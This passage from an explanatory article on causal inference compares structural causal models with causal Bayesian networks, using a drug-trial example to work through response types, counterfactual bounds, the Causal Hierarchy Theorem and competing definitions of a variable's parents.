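P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) = P(fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) = vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) = P(fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) = vᵢ)

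In the last step, we can drop the conditioning on the earlier variables because Uᵢ is independent of them. The remaining expression depends on the earlier variables only through the parents, so it equals P(vᵢ | paᵢ). By the chain rule, the joint distribution is then the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. This is the Bayesian network factorisation, which is equivalent to the Markov condition.

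In the severity model, for example, Z and X depend only on U_Z and U_X, so neither gives any information about U_Y. The recovery rate among severe cases who took the drug is therefore the probability that U_Y is at most 0.5, which is 0.5.

The proof also covers interventions. If we replace the function for X with a constant, the new model still has no cycles and its noise terms are still independent, so its distribution factorises too. X takes its chosen value with probability 1. Every other variable keeps its function and noise, and so keeps its conditional distribution given its parents. Multiplying these distributions gives the truncated factorisation, so every SCM of this kind yields a causal Bayesian network. The proof would fail if, for instance, a hidden factor affected both U_X and U_Y, because we could then learn something about a patient's U_Y from whether she took the drug.

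Pearl and Thomas Verma presented the theorem in 1991, although Pearl says that earlier work already implied it. The proof places no restrictions on the form of the functions or the distribution of each noise term, so researchers can infer independencies from the graph before measuring anything. Pearl thinks people do this all the time. Most of us are confident that bean prices in China have nothing to do with traffic in Los Angeles, without knowing the probabilities. He suggests that we reach this conclusion by asking whether anything could affect both, which he finds easier than judging independencies directly. He expressed the same preference in his exchange with Dawid.

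Conversely, we can construct functions and noise for any Bayesian network, usually in more than one way.

### From guinea pigs to the do-operator

Wright developed his method to study heredity. In 1920 he wanted to know how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns genes and environment each explained. As Dong (2024) describes in *Wright's path analysis*, Wright drew arrows to each animal's coat pattern from its heredity, from the environment it shared with its litter-mates, and from a third factor that he attributed mostly to irregularities in development. This third factor covered whatever the other two did not explain, much as U does in the drug example.

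Wright gave each arrow a path coefficient, a number that measured how much of the variation in the effect came from that cause. The squares of the three coefficients had to add up to 1. He also worked out that multiplying the coefficients along each path connecting two litter-mates in the diagram, then adding up the products, should give the correlation between them. He could measure the correlations and knew some of the coefficients from Mendel's laws, so he could solve for the rest. In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for about 42% of the variation and irregular development for about 57.5%, leaving almost nothing for the shared environment.

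Dong stresses that Wright had to know the causal relationships before he started, and that he assumed effects were linear and additive, with no feedback. Few statisticians took notice at first. The influential statistician Karl Pearson thought that science should replace causation with correlation, but Dong argues that his hostility only partly explains this neglect. Wright's diagrams were also unfamiliar, and statisticians were not yet used to reasoning from explicit models.

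Economists had to deal with feedback, because prices affect sales and sales affect prices. Here is a simple market with invented numbers:

quantity = 100 − 2 × price + u₁

price = 5 + 0.25 × quantity + u₂

If both noise terms are zero, the market settles at 60 units and a price of 20. If demand then rises so that u₁ = 15, it settles at 70 units and a price of 22.5. A statistician who saw many such changes in demand would find that sales are four units higher for each extra unit of price. The −2 in the first equation differs because it is the effect of *setting* the price. If the government fixed the price at 10 with u₁ at zero, we would replace the second equation, and buyers would take 80 units.

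The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo made this point in 1943. He showed that the coefficients in a pair of simultaneous equations are not the slopes that a statistician would find in the data. To explain what the coefficients do mean, he considered a government that keeps national income constant by adjusting its spending, while the equations for consumption and investment stay the same. He thought it "only natural" that the equations should apply in such a case, since economists had this kind of experiment in mind when they wrote them.

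In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) tried to define when a parameter in a set of simultaneous equations has a causal interpretation. According to Pearl, they simplified Haavelmo's adjustment to "wiping out" an equation. In 1993 Pearl and, separately, the philosopher Peter Spirtes and his co-authors translated this into removing the arrows that point to a variable, which led to Pearl's do-operator.

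In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, the economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto call Haavelmo's 1943 paper "the first rigorous treatment of causality". Pearl overstates when he says that all current formal methods of causal inference are based on Haavelmo's idea of changing one equation and keeping the rest, since Dawid's method has no equations to change. Economists and statisticians took a long time to agree on what Haavelmo had shown. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth argued about whether the coefficients in such equations had any clear meaning, and both quoted Haavelmo in support.

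### Pearl's case for functions

In *Causality*, Pearl contrasts two pictures of nature. SCMs fit the one he associates with Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which the laws of nature are deterministic and things look random only because we do not know all the relevant conditions. Causal Bayesian networks fit the one he associates with quantum mechanics, in which the laws themselves are probabilistic. Pearl prefers Laplace's picture, which he calls "quasi-deterministic", because he considers it more general, closer to human intuition, and necessary for counterfactuals.

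He means "more general" in the sense that functions with random inputs can reproduce any probability table, whereas probability tables can only approximate functions. The first claim is right, and the coin model is an example. The second is false if we count a function as a probability table of 0s and 1s, as Galhotra and Halpern do. If we add U_Z, U_X and U_Y to the severity graph as ordinary nodes, the whole SCM becomes a Bayesian network with six variables.

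However, the SCM contains more information than the network without the noise. We can calculate the 0.7 and the 0.4 from the function for Y and the distribution of U, but we cannot tell from those two numbers which patients the drug helped. "More detailed" may therefore describe the SCM better than "more general". Some causal models are more general than SCMs. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2026) develops Halpern's 2000 suggestion to let a causal law allow several outcomes for the same inputs. A structural function is the special case in which the law allows only one.

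Pearl claims that people intuitively expect events to have causes that fully explain them. If a lamp does not come on, we look for a blown bulb or a loose wire, and we would not be satisfied if an electrician told us it was just chance. Pearl notes that the few quantum experiments that conflict with this expectation cause surprise and disbelief. He wants a theory of causation to preserve these intuitions because he thinks philosophers have always tested their accounts against them.

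Lange and Kording (2025) describe human thinking differently. In *Causality in the human niche*, they argue that it is often useful to treat the effects of our actions as probabilistic, even if the world is deterministic. For example, we expect flipping a switch to *usually* turn on the light. They also argue that SCMs are poorly suited to representing how people transfer their knowledge of cups to bowls. This criticism seems to apply to Bayesian networks too, so it does not help us choose between the two. But their first argument suggests that people may think in probabilities when they plan, and look for hidden causes when something goes wrong. A separate objection to determinism is that, even if Pearl is right about our intuitions, they may be a poor guide to whether every outcome has a complete set of causes.

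The argument from counterfactuals matters most for the rest of the comparison. Pearl says that we cannot define "the probability that B happened because of A" in a purely probabilistic model. In an SCM, the outcome that a patient would have had with X = x is the value of Y when we replace the function for X with x and keep all of her noise the same. The severe case above did not take the drug and did not recover, but with the same U_Y of 0.45 she would have recovered if she had taken it. The Bayesian network gives severe cases a 0.2 chance of recovery without the drug and a 0.5 chance with it, but it contains nothing that connects the two outcomes for the same person.

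Pearl thinks fixed functions are useful in practice as well as in philosophy. A doctor usually has to decide on treatment for a patient she has already examined, and the treatment might change some of the symptoms she found. The probabilities in a Bayesian network describe patients in general, and those for a particular patient change with that patient's symptoms. The functions stay the same, so the doctor can use the symptoms to learn about the patient's noise and then work out what the treatment would do.

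But these answers depend on having the right functions. In the coin model the drug never harms anyone, since any patient whose U is below 0.4 also has a U below 0.7. This follows from the function we chose, and nothing in the trial supports it. Some patients might recover only if they *don't* take the drug, and if enough others recover only if they do, the recovery rates would still be 70% and 40%.

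## One Bayesian network, many structural models: where counterfactuals differ

As many as 30% of patients could be people who would recover without the drug but not with it, and the trial's results would be the same. The causal Bayesian network would also be the same, but the structural causal model (SCM) would be different. A recipe that turns any Bayesian network into an SCM helps show how far such models can differ.

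### From a probability table to a function

Suppose a patient without the drug gets worse with probability 0.2, stays the same with probability 0.5 and improves with probability 0.3. We can lay these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "worse" runs from 0 to 0.2, "same" from 0.2 to 0.7 and "improves" from 0.7 to 1. We draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and read off the outcome from the stretch it lands in. Each outcome has the right probability because the chance of landing in a stretch equals its length. With the drug, the stretches might have lengths 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, in the same order. A patient with U = 0.55 then stays the same without the drug and improves with it.

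In symbols, let F(y | pa) be the cumulative distribution of Y, which is the probability that Y is at most y when its parents have the values pa. The inverse, F⁻¹(u | pa), is the smallest y for which F(y | pa) is at least u. The structural function is

Y = F⁻¹(U | pa)

If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the structural function F⁻¹(U | pa) gives the right probabilities, because its value is at most y exactly when U is at most F(y | pa), which has probability F(y | pa).

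The method also works for continuous variables. Suppose recovery time T is exponentially distributed, with a mean m of 10 days without the drug and 5 days with it. Then F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m), and inverting it gives T = −m ln(1 − U). A patient with U = 0.5 takes 6.9 days to recover without the drug and 3.5 days with it.

To convert a whole network, we apply the recipe to every variable and give each one its own independent noise term U. Because the noise terms are independent and the graph has no cycles, the proof in the previous section applies. The SCM therefore has the same joint distribution as the network and gives the same result for every intervention.

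Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved this for variables with a finite number of values. In their example, Y is true with probability 0.7 when X is true and 0.2 when X is false, so the function makes Y true when the noise is at most 0.7 if X is true, or at most 0.2 if X is false. They expected the theorem to extend to continuous variables but did not prove it. Evans (2015), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, defines the functional form for variables of almost any kind, including those whose value is a whole random path, such as the motion of a particle in a liquid. He notes that we lose no generality by making all the noise uniform between 0 and 1, and that a distribution can take this form exactly when it satisfies the Markov condition.

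The recipe can produce functions that are not causal. If we apply it to the graph Y → X, in which recovery is the parent of the drug, we get a function that computes whether a patient took the drug from whether she recovered. That function fits the trial's counts perfectly. Druzdzel and Simon therefore added a theorem about causation. They proved that a network reflects the causal structure of a system if and only if each variable and its parents belong to a separate mechanism, and something outside the system determines the value of each variable without parents. They stress that no formal test can establish this, because whether an equation describes a mechanism depends on what the equation means.

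### Response types

In the coin model, where Y = 1 exactly when U ≤ 0.4 + 0.3X, the noise U can take infinitely many values. But two patients with U = 0.1 and U = 0.2 will have the same outcome as each other whatever value we give X, so the difference between their noise values doesn't affect any answer. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, used this to simplify the noise by grouping all the values that lead to the same outcome for every setting of the parents. Each group corresponds to one response type, a complete rule for how the variable responds to its parents.

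With one binary parent and a binary outcome, there are four response types:

| Response type | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Helped | Does not recover | Recovers |
| Hurt | Recovers | Does not recover |
| Never recovers | Does not recover | Does not recover |

A canonical SCM uses the response type as the noise, and its function looks up the outcome in this table. The coin model's three groups of patients are three of these types, and no patient is of the hurt type. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) credits the name "canonical representation" to the textbook by Peters and co-authors and the idea to Balke and Pearl. He describes the method as placing a probability distribution directly on the functions from cause to effect, instead of on an abstract noise variable. Whether a patient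 has a response type before anyone treats her is a separate philosophical question.

The number of response types grows quickly with the number of parents. If a variable has r possible values and its parents have m possible joint settings, it has r^m response types, because each type assigns one of the r values to each setting. A binary variable has 2 types with no parents, 4 with one binary parent, 16 with two, 256 with three and 65,536 with four. In the severity model, Z has 2 types, X has 4 because it responds to severity, and Y has 16 because it responds to both severity and the drug. One of Y's 16 types describes a patient who recovers unless her case is severe and she doesn't get the drug.

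Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, count nⁿ types when the treatment and the outcome each have n values. Five doses and five outcomes give 3,125 types, and ten of each give ten billion. The number of types is finite as long as the observed variables have finitely many values. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) assumes such variables but allows the noise to be continuous.

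If a parent is continuous, such as a dose, a response type is a curve showing the outcome at every dose. Evans warns that we cannot build such a curve by sampling its height independently at each dose. The result would be so irregular that the outcome at the dose a patient received would not have a well-defined probability distribution.

### What the trial leaves open

Let a, h, d and n be the shares of patients in the four types, in the order of the table. Everyone who always recovers and everyone in the helped type recovers with the drug. Without it, everyone who always recovers and everyone in the hurt type does. The trial therefore gives us two equations, and the shares must also add up to 1:

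a + h = 0.7

a + d = 0.4

a + h + d + n = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h − d = 0.3, so the share of patients helped must exceed the share hurt by 30 percentage points. The trial does not determine either share. If we choose a value for d, the others follow: h = 0.3 + d, a = 0.4 − d and n = 0.3 − d. None of the four shares can be negative, so d can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

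| Hurt (d) | Helped | Always recover | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The top row is the coin model, which we can call the no-harm model. Here is a function for the bottom row, the harm model, with the same uniform noise:

- without the drug, Y = 1 exactly when U ≤ 0.4
- with the drug, Y = 1 exactly when U ≥ 0.3

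A random number between 0 and 1 is at least 0.3 with probability 0.7, so the recovery rates are again 70% and 40%. In both models, 35% of all patients take the drug and recover, and the other three cells of the trial's table match too. Interventions also have the same effects in both models. Giving everyone the drug leads to 70% recovery, and withholding it leads to 40%. If we could set recovery directly, half the patients would still take the drug. No observation or experiment on X and Y can distinguish the two models.

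But the two models describe very different drugs. In either model, if a thousand patients take the drug instead of going without, 300 more recover. In the no-harm model, 300 people benefit and nobody is harmed. In the harm model, 600 benefit and 300 are harmed. A doctor who believed the harm model would have a strong reason to look for a way to identify the patients who would be harmed before treating them.

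Larger networks leave more freedom in choosing the structural model. In the severity model, the table for Y contains four recovery rates, but specifying the shares of 16 response types takes 15 numbers. Neither observations nor interventions on the three variables can determine the remaining 11.

### Working out a counterfactual

Now we can ask about one of the 350 patients who took the drug and recovered. Would she have failed to recover without it? If we have an SCM, we can answer in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

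1. Update the distribution of the noise on everything we know about the patient.
2. Replace the function for X with X = 0 and leave the other functions alone.
3. Use the updated noise and the new set of functions to compute Y.

In the no-harm model, given that she took the drug and recovered, her U is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.7. Setting X = 0 lowers her threshold for recovery to 0.4, so she would not have recovered if her U is between 0.4 and 0.7. The probability of this is 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7, or about 43%.

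In the harm model, the same evidence means that her U is at least 0.3. Without the drug she fails to recover if her U is between 0.4 and 1, which has probability 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7, or about 86%. Of the 350 patients, 150 would not have recovered without the drug in the no-harm model, compared with 300 in the harm model.

For any value of d, the answer is the share of helped patients among those who recover with the drug, h / (a + h) = (0.3 + d) / 0.7.

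Updating the noise makes the answer specific to this patient. Among patients in general, 60% fail to recover without the drug. In the no-harm model, her recovery is evidence that she has a low U and would probably have done better than average without the drug, while in the harm model it is evidence that she would have done worse than average.

Balke and Pearl illustrate the same point with a party. Bob attends 90% of the time when Ann attends, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Tonight both stayed away. If Bob misses parties that Ann attends only when something like illness prevents him from going, there is about a 90% probability that he would have come if Ann had. Suppose instead that he misses them only when he is angry with Ann, in which case he does the opposite of whatever she does. Since both stayed away, he is not angry, and he would certainly have come if she had.

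According to Balke and Pearl, a Bayesian network cannot settle counterfactual questions because it does not specify which facts about the actual situation would still hold in the imagined one. An SCM does specify this, since its exogenous noise has the same values in both.

### Twin networks

The updating step can be awkward in a larger model. In the severity model, U_Z and U_X are independent, but they become dependent once we know that a patient took the drug. If her U_X was 0.5, for instance, she must be a severe case, because mild cases take the drug only if their U_X is at most 0.2. We therefore have to track the joint distribution of all the noise, even if we only want to know about one variable.

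Balke and Pearl avoid this by drawing the actual and imagined worlds in a single graph, called a twin network. For the drug, the graph has nodes X and Y for what happened, X\* and Y\* for what would have happened, and one set of noise terms with arrows into both pairs. To imagine the patient without the drug, we set X\* = 0 and remove the arrow into it. The three steps then reduce to one conditional probability, P(Y\* = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), which we can compute with any method for Bayesian networks. The twin() function in the software package bnlearn builds this graph. According to bnlearn's *Interventions and counterfactuals*, the package must first convert the network into an SCM to separate the noise in each node, so that both copies can share it.

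We can also find independencies in a twin network by moralisation. X and Y\* are independent when we have observed nothing else, so knowing whether a patient took the drug doesn't help us predict how she would have done without it. If we also learn whether she recovered, X and Y\* become dependent, because Y is a common child of X and the noise that Y shares with Y\*, just as rain and the sprinkler became dependent when we learned that the pavement was wet.

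The two-world model of Mlodozeniec and colleagues looks similar, but its worlds share only θ, the rates for the whole population. It therefore gives a new patient without the drug a 40% chance of recovery, whatever happened to the original patient. In a twin network, the worlds also share the patient's own noise, which requires the extra assumptions.

### The same problem with doses

De Lara gives an example with a continuous outcome, an imaginary trial in which patients receive a random dose t between 0 and 10. Their health scores follow a normal distribution with mean m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14) and standard deviation 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. The counterfactual question is what she would have scored with a dose of 6, for which the average is 9.7.

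De Lara's first model adds the same noise to the average at every dose. Alice is 2.8 points below average at a dose of 4, so at a dose of 6 she would also be 2.8 points below average and score 6.9. His second model reverses the sign of the noise for doses above 5, so she would be 2.8 points above average and score 12.6. In a third model, the noise is a random curve in which a patient's deviations from the average at doses 4 and 6 have a correlation of about 0.61. Alice would then score about 8.0, give or take 0.8. All three models produce the same bell curve at every dose, so they would fit the data from a trial of any size equally well.

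De Lara points out that a common type of model, in which the outcome is an average plus noise, always preserves rank, whatever the formula for the average. A patient who does worse than most others at one dose therefore does worse than most others at every dose. A researcher who chooses such a model for its simplicity also fixes its answers to every question about what would have happened to individual patients, perhaps without noticing.

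The inverse-cumulative recipe has the same side effect, since it uses one U for a patient whatever values the outcome's parents take. For a binary treatment and outcome, it always gives a model in which the treatment either harms nobody or helps nobody. Converting the trial's network with this recipe would give a probability of 3/7 for the recovered patient. That number would look like a result of the trial, but it depends on the assumption that d = 0, which comes from the recipe.

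De Lara's remedy is to estimate the distribution of outcomes at each dose from data and then, as a separate step, openly choose how one patient's outcomes at different doses are related. He describes this choice as arbitrary and impossible to refute. It may be less arbitrary than he suggests, since doctors often know something about how a drug works, but he is right that the trial does not support one choice over another.

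### Bounds on the probability

Beckers describes Pearl's method as assuming that one canonical SCM is the true one. Since we rarely know which, the best we can usually do is to find the range of answers that fit the data. (One proposal for choosing a single canonical SCM is to treat a patient's outcomes with and without the drug as independent, but this adds an assumption too.)

For a patient who had the treatment and the outcome, Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the treatment. They call it the probability of necessity. Let p₁ be the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ the rate without it, both from a randomised trial. We can find the limits on h, the share of helped patients, as follows:

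- Helped patients recover with the drug, so h is at most p₁.
- They don't recover without it, so h is at most 1 − p₀.
- Since h − d = p₁ − p₀ and d is at least 0, h is at least p₁ − p₀. It is also at least 0.

The coin flip makes the response types equally common in both arms of the trial, so we can divide by p₁ to get the share of helped patients among those who recovered with the drug:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

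For our drug, the limits are 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7 and 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7, the answers from the no-harm and harm models. Tian and Pearl's bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or further assumptions. Here that is because every value between 3/7 and 6/7 is the right answer for some d.

If we assume that the drug hurts nobody, then d = 0 and the answer is 3/7. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Balke and Pearl make the same assumption about the party when they suppose that Bob is never spiteful. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity is 1 − p₀/p₁, a formula epidemiologists often use to estimate what proportion of cases a risk factor caused. Tian and Pearl object that many of them use it without stating the assumptions that justify it.

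This matters in court, for example when X is exposure to a chemical and Y is a disease, with the same rates of 70% and 40%. Courts have often held a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above one half. Here the exposure multiplies the risk by only 1.75, so a court using this rule would reject the claim. But the probability of necessity could be anything from 3/7 to 6/7, so the claimant may well be right that the chemical probably caused her illness. Tian and Pearl therefore describe the courts' rule as conservative.

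### Narrowing the range

Other data can help without any assumption about d. Suppose we have the trial results and also the records, without severity, of the thousand patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. If these patients resemble the ones in the trial, 400 of them would recover if nobody took the drug. Of the 500 who did not take it, 260 recovered. The other 140 who would recover without the drug must therefore be among the 500 who took it.

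Of the patients who took the drug, 290 recovered. At most 140 of them would have recovered without it, so at least 150 owe their recovery to the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 150/290, or 52%. It could be as high as 100%, because the 140 patients who would have recovered without the drug might all be among the 210 who took it and did not recover. These bounds agree with Tian and Pearl's general formula for combining the two kinds of data. The severity SCM, in which the drug never harms anyone, gives the lower bound, 52%.

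We learned something new from the records because sicker patients were more likely to choose the drug. Shu and Li show that if the choice of treatment did not depend on patients' response types, such records would add nothing to the trial. Confounding therefore makes the records more useful for counterfactuals, though it also makes the drug's average effect harder to estimate from them.

Kuroki and Cai (2006), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, narrow the range by computing bounds for each group of patients and then combining them. Suppose the records do include severity. Of the 400 severe cases who took the drug, 200 recovered, and 80 of the 400 would have recovered without it, so between 120 and 200 owe their recovery to the drug. Of the 100 mild cases who took it, 90 recovered, and 60 of the 100 would have recovered without it, so between 30 and 40 owe their recovery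 to the drug. The total is between 150 and 240 of the 290 who recovered, or between 52% and 83%.

Severity also limits how much harm the drug could do. Only 20% of severe cases recover without the drug, so it can hurt at most 20% of them. Only 10% of mild cases fail to recover with it, so it can hurt at most 10% of them. The largest possible value of d falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

Sometimes we can even refute the assumption that a drug harms nobody. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which 25% of patients would survive if everyone took a drug and 40% would survive if no one did. When doctors decide who gets it, about 44% survive. If the drug harmed nobody, giving it to everyone would be the best possible policy, and if it helped nobody, giving it to no one would be. Since the doctors do better than either policy, the drug must help some patients and harm others.

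In this example the full SCM is known, so Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate how well the doctors choose. Among the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have survived with the drug. Among the untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died if they had taken it.

For treatments and outcomes with more than two values, sharp bounds took much longer to find. Balke had shown how to treat the problem as a linear programme, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when other sums are known. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of response type and treatment received. With two values there are eight unknowns, and Balke's computer program could derive formulas for the bounds. With n values there are nⁿ × n, which is 1,024 for four values and a hundred billion for ten. In 2024 Li and Pearl published bounds that were valid but not sharp.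 Shu and co-authors found better formulas in 2026 but could confirm their sharpness only for three and four values.

Shu and Li proved in October 2026 that the formulas are sharp for any number of values. Their proof depends on discarding information that is irrelevant to the question. If a shop wants to know how many customers would buy the large size at a low price and the small size at a high price, it matters only whether each customer would do the first, the second, both or neither, even if there are many other prices and sizes. If a question involves k such conditions, there are at most 2^k groups to consider for each treatment, instead of nⁿ response types.

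### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The drug trial is a typical case, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The theorem covers acyclic SCMs with finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many values. The noise terms need not be independent.

The theorem relies on a definition of "collapse". Suppose M is the true SCM. The counterfactual layer collapses to the interventional layer if every SCM with the same endogenous variables and the same interventional distributions as M also has the same counterfactual distributions. Experiments alone would then be enough to answer every counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues define the collapse of the interventional layer to the observational layer in the same way.

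The theorem treats SCMs that give the same answers to all counterfactual questions as equivalent, and represents each group of equivalent SCMs as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which any layer collapses to a lower one have Lebesgue measure zero in this space. Lebesgue measure is the mathematical term for length, area or volume, so the collapsing models are like a line drawn on a square, which contains infinitely many points but has no area. If we picked an SCM at random from any smooth distribution over this space, the probability of a collapse would be zero. This is what "almost always" means in the summary "the layers almost always remain distinct".

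The "almost" is needed only for the counterfactual layer. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the interventional layer never collapses to the observational one, whatever the true SCM is. The counterfactual layer can collapse to the interventional one in exceptional cases. For example, if every patient who took the drug recovered, the drug could not have hurt anyone, so d would be 0 and we could work out the share of each response type from the trial.

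The drug example also shows how the proof works at the top of the ladder. Suppose we take a small share ε of patients from the "always recovers" type and the same share from the "never recovers" type, then turn one group into helped patients and the other into hurt patients. The recovery rates with and without the drug don't change, because any recoveries lost are matched by recoveries gained. All observational and experimental distributions over X and Y therefore stay the same, but the counterfactuals change. Bareinboim and colleagues make a similar exchange with ε = 0.005 in a three-variable model, and prove that some such change is possible in almost every SCM.

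Even without a collapse, we may be able to answer some counterfactual questions from data, because a collapse requires that *all* of them have answers. For example, we have already combined the trial with the records to find that 140 of the 500 patients who chose the drug, or 28%, would have recovered without it.

The theorem compares M with every SCM that has the same variables, including those with different graphs, so assumptions that narrow this set can still help. If we know the graph and that the noise terms are independent, we can work out the effects of interventions from observations, as we did for the severity example. If we also assume that the drug hurts nobody, we can work out the 3/7. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal inference generally needs some assumptions of this kind, and the rest of their chapter covers what we can learn with a graph.

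The theorem also doesn't show how much the answers vary. If a drug raised the recovery rate from 10% to 95%, the bounds on the probability of necessity would be 89% and 95%, a difference few people would care about. Exceptions with measure zero also need not be rare in practice. Engineers try to build light switches and brakes that work every time, and if they succeeded perfectly, their products would be among the exceptions. The theorem would still hold, but a random draw from a smooth distribution would poorly describe how such systems come about.

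Finally, the theorem assumes that some SCM generated the data. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the hierarchy exists once we accept that an SCM can represent what is being studied, and they mention Dawid among those who doubt that counterfactuals are meaningful. Dawid could accept the theorem and still think that the patient's question has no answer. If experiments almost never settle counterfactuals, that might be a reason to make further assumptions, as Pearl does, or to stop asking counterfactual questions.

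Suppose a trial finds no average effect because half the patients recover with the drug and half without it. The probability of necessity could then be anything from 0 to 1, because the drug might do nothing to anyone or might reverse every patient's outcome. In an SCM where the drug does nothing, the function for recovery does not need the drug as an input, so it is not clear from the trial whether to draw an arrow from the drug to recovery.

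## What makes one variable a parent of another

Two researchers could agree about a trial's results but draw different graphs because they mean different things by "parent". If a trial finds that a drug has no average effect on recovery, one researcher might leave out the arrow from the drug to recovery because even a larger trial would show no difference. The other might draw it because she suspects that the drug cures some patients and harms equally many others. The literature contains at least four definitions of "parent", which usually give the same parents.

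### Four definitions

The loosest definition, which we have used so far, is that X is a parent of Y if the model's graph has an arrow from X to Y. Neither the Markov condition nor the truncated factorisation rules out superfluous arrows. If the drug does nothing, we can still draw an arrow from it to recovery and give recovery a table with two identical rows, without changing any prediction.

Given a probability distribution and an ordering of the variables, a variable's Markovian parents are a minimal set of earlier variables that screens it off from all the other earlier ones. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl builds a graph by going through the variables in order and drawing an arrow to each one from its Markovian parents.

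This procedure does not use interventions, so the arrows depend on the order we choose for the variables. Pearl invites readers to rebuild the sprinkler graph in the order slippery pavement, season, sprinkler, rain, wet pavement. With typical probabilities, the slippery pavement becomes a parent of the season, the sprinkler has two parents, and rain and the wet pavement have three each. The new graph represents the same distribution with nine arrows instead of five.

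The interventional definition replaces the ordering with an experiment. X is an interventional parent of Y if changing X, while we hold all the other variables fixed, changes the distribution of Y. In symbols, there are two values x and x′, and a setting k of the remaining variables, for which

P(Y | do(X = x, rest = k)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′, rest = k))

Giudice and colleagues define the arrows of a causal Bayesian network in nearly this way. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* similarly interprets each missing arrow as meaning no causal influence, and proves that the resulting definitions are equivalent to the earlier ones.

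Functional parents belong to structural causal models. Pearl describes them informally as the variables that directly determine a variable's value. In a linear equation, they are the ones with nonzero coefficients. Bongers and colleagues give an exact definition. Let x be a setting of all the endogenous variables and e a setting of all the noise, and write x₋ₖ and e₋ₖ for the same settings with variable k left out. Then k is a parent of variable i if there is *no* (measurable) function f̃ᵢ such that, for almost every e and for all x,

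xᵢ = fᵢ(x, e) ⟺ xᵢ = f̃ᵢ(x₋ₖ, e₋ₖ)

A variable k is a parent of another variable if we cannot rewrite the other's structural function without k. Noise variables can be parents but have no parents themselves.

The double arrow means that the two equations hold for exactly the same values. Without cycles, this means the two functions always give the same result. With cycles, the functions can differ even though the equations hold for the same values. For example, x = x − x² seems to make x an input to itself, but it holds exactly when x = 0, so we can write x = 0 instead.

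### Almost every noise value, but every parent value

"For almost every e" means we ignore noise values whose total probability is zero. Suppose the drug makes a difference only to patients whose U is exactly 0.5, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of meeting such a patient is zero, so the drug is not a parent of recovery. Bongers and colleagues justify this by citing the usual practice of treating random variables as the same if they differ with probability zero.

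"For all x" is stricter, because it includes combinations of values that never occur. If a hospital never prescribes the drug, X is always 0, but X is still a parent of recovery if patients would respond to it. A noise variable that always has the same value is not a parent of anything, because we can write its value into the function as a constant. The two cases differ because an intervention can give X a value it has never had, but does not change the distribution of the noise.

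Bongers and colleagues also have a technical reason for not writing "for almost every x". A model with cycles may have several observational distributions or none, so the phrase would not always have a definite meaning.

The order of the two phrases also matters. Suppose a drug cures a patient only if the dose X, between 0 and 1, exactly equals her personal number U. Every patient has a dose that cures her, so no function of U alone gives the right outcomes, and the dose is a functional parent. But any dose chosen in advance fails for almost every patient, so a definition with the phrases in the opposite order would not count the dose as a parent. A trial of any fixed dose would show no cures either, so the dose is not an interventional parent. This drug is far-fetched, but a fair coin can also make a variable a functional parent without making it an interventional one.

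### A fair coin can hide a parent

Let X be the coin flip that decides who takes the drug, and let U be a second fair coin, independent of the first. Here are two models of recovery:

- Y = U
- Y = X XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y has probability 1/4, so the recovery rate is one half with or without the drug. Setting X or Y from outside also gives the same results in both. X is therefore neither a Markovian nor an interventional parent of Y in either model.

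In the XOR model, however, X is a functional parent of Y. If U = 0, changing X from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1, so no function of U alone can replace X XOR U. This model describes a drug that helps patients with U = 0 and hurts those with U = 1. In the other model, half the patients recover whether or not they take the drug, and the other half never recover.

In *On Structural Equations versus Causal Bayes Networks*, Pearl (2012) saw no reason to discourage people from starting with causal Bayesian networks, because he considered the difference between them and structural models too small to matter. When drawing the diagram, people build a structural model by asking which factors determine a variable's value, and a causal Bayesian network by asking whether wiggling one variable would change the probability of another. "Rarely do they differ", he wrote, and he pointed to an example on page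 35 of *Causality*.

The example on that page is a trial in which half the patients die with the treatment and half without it. In Pearl's first model, death is Y = U₂, where U₂ is a fair coin. In the second it is

Y = X × U₂ + (1 − X) × (1 − U₂)

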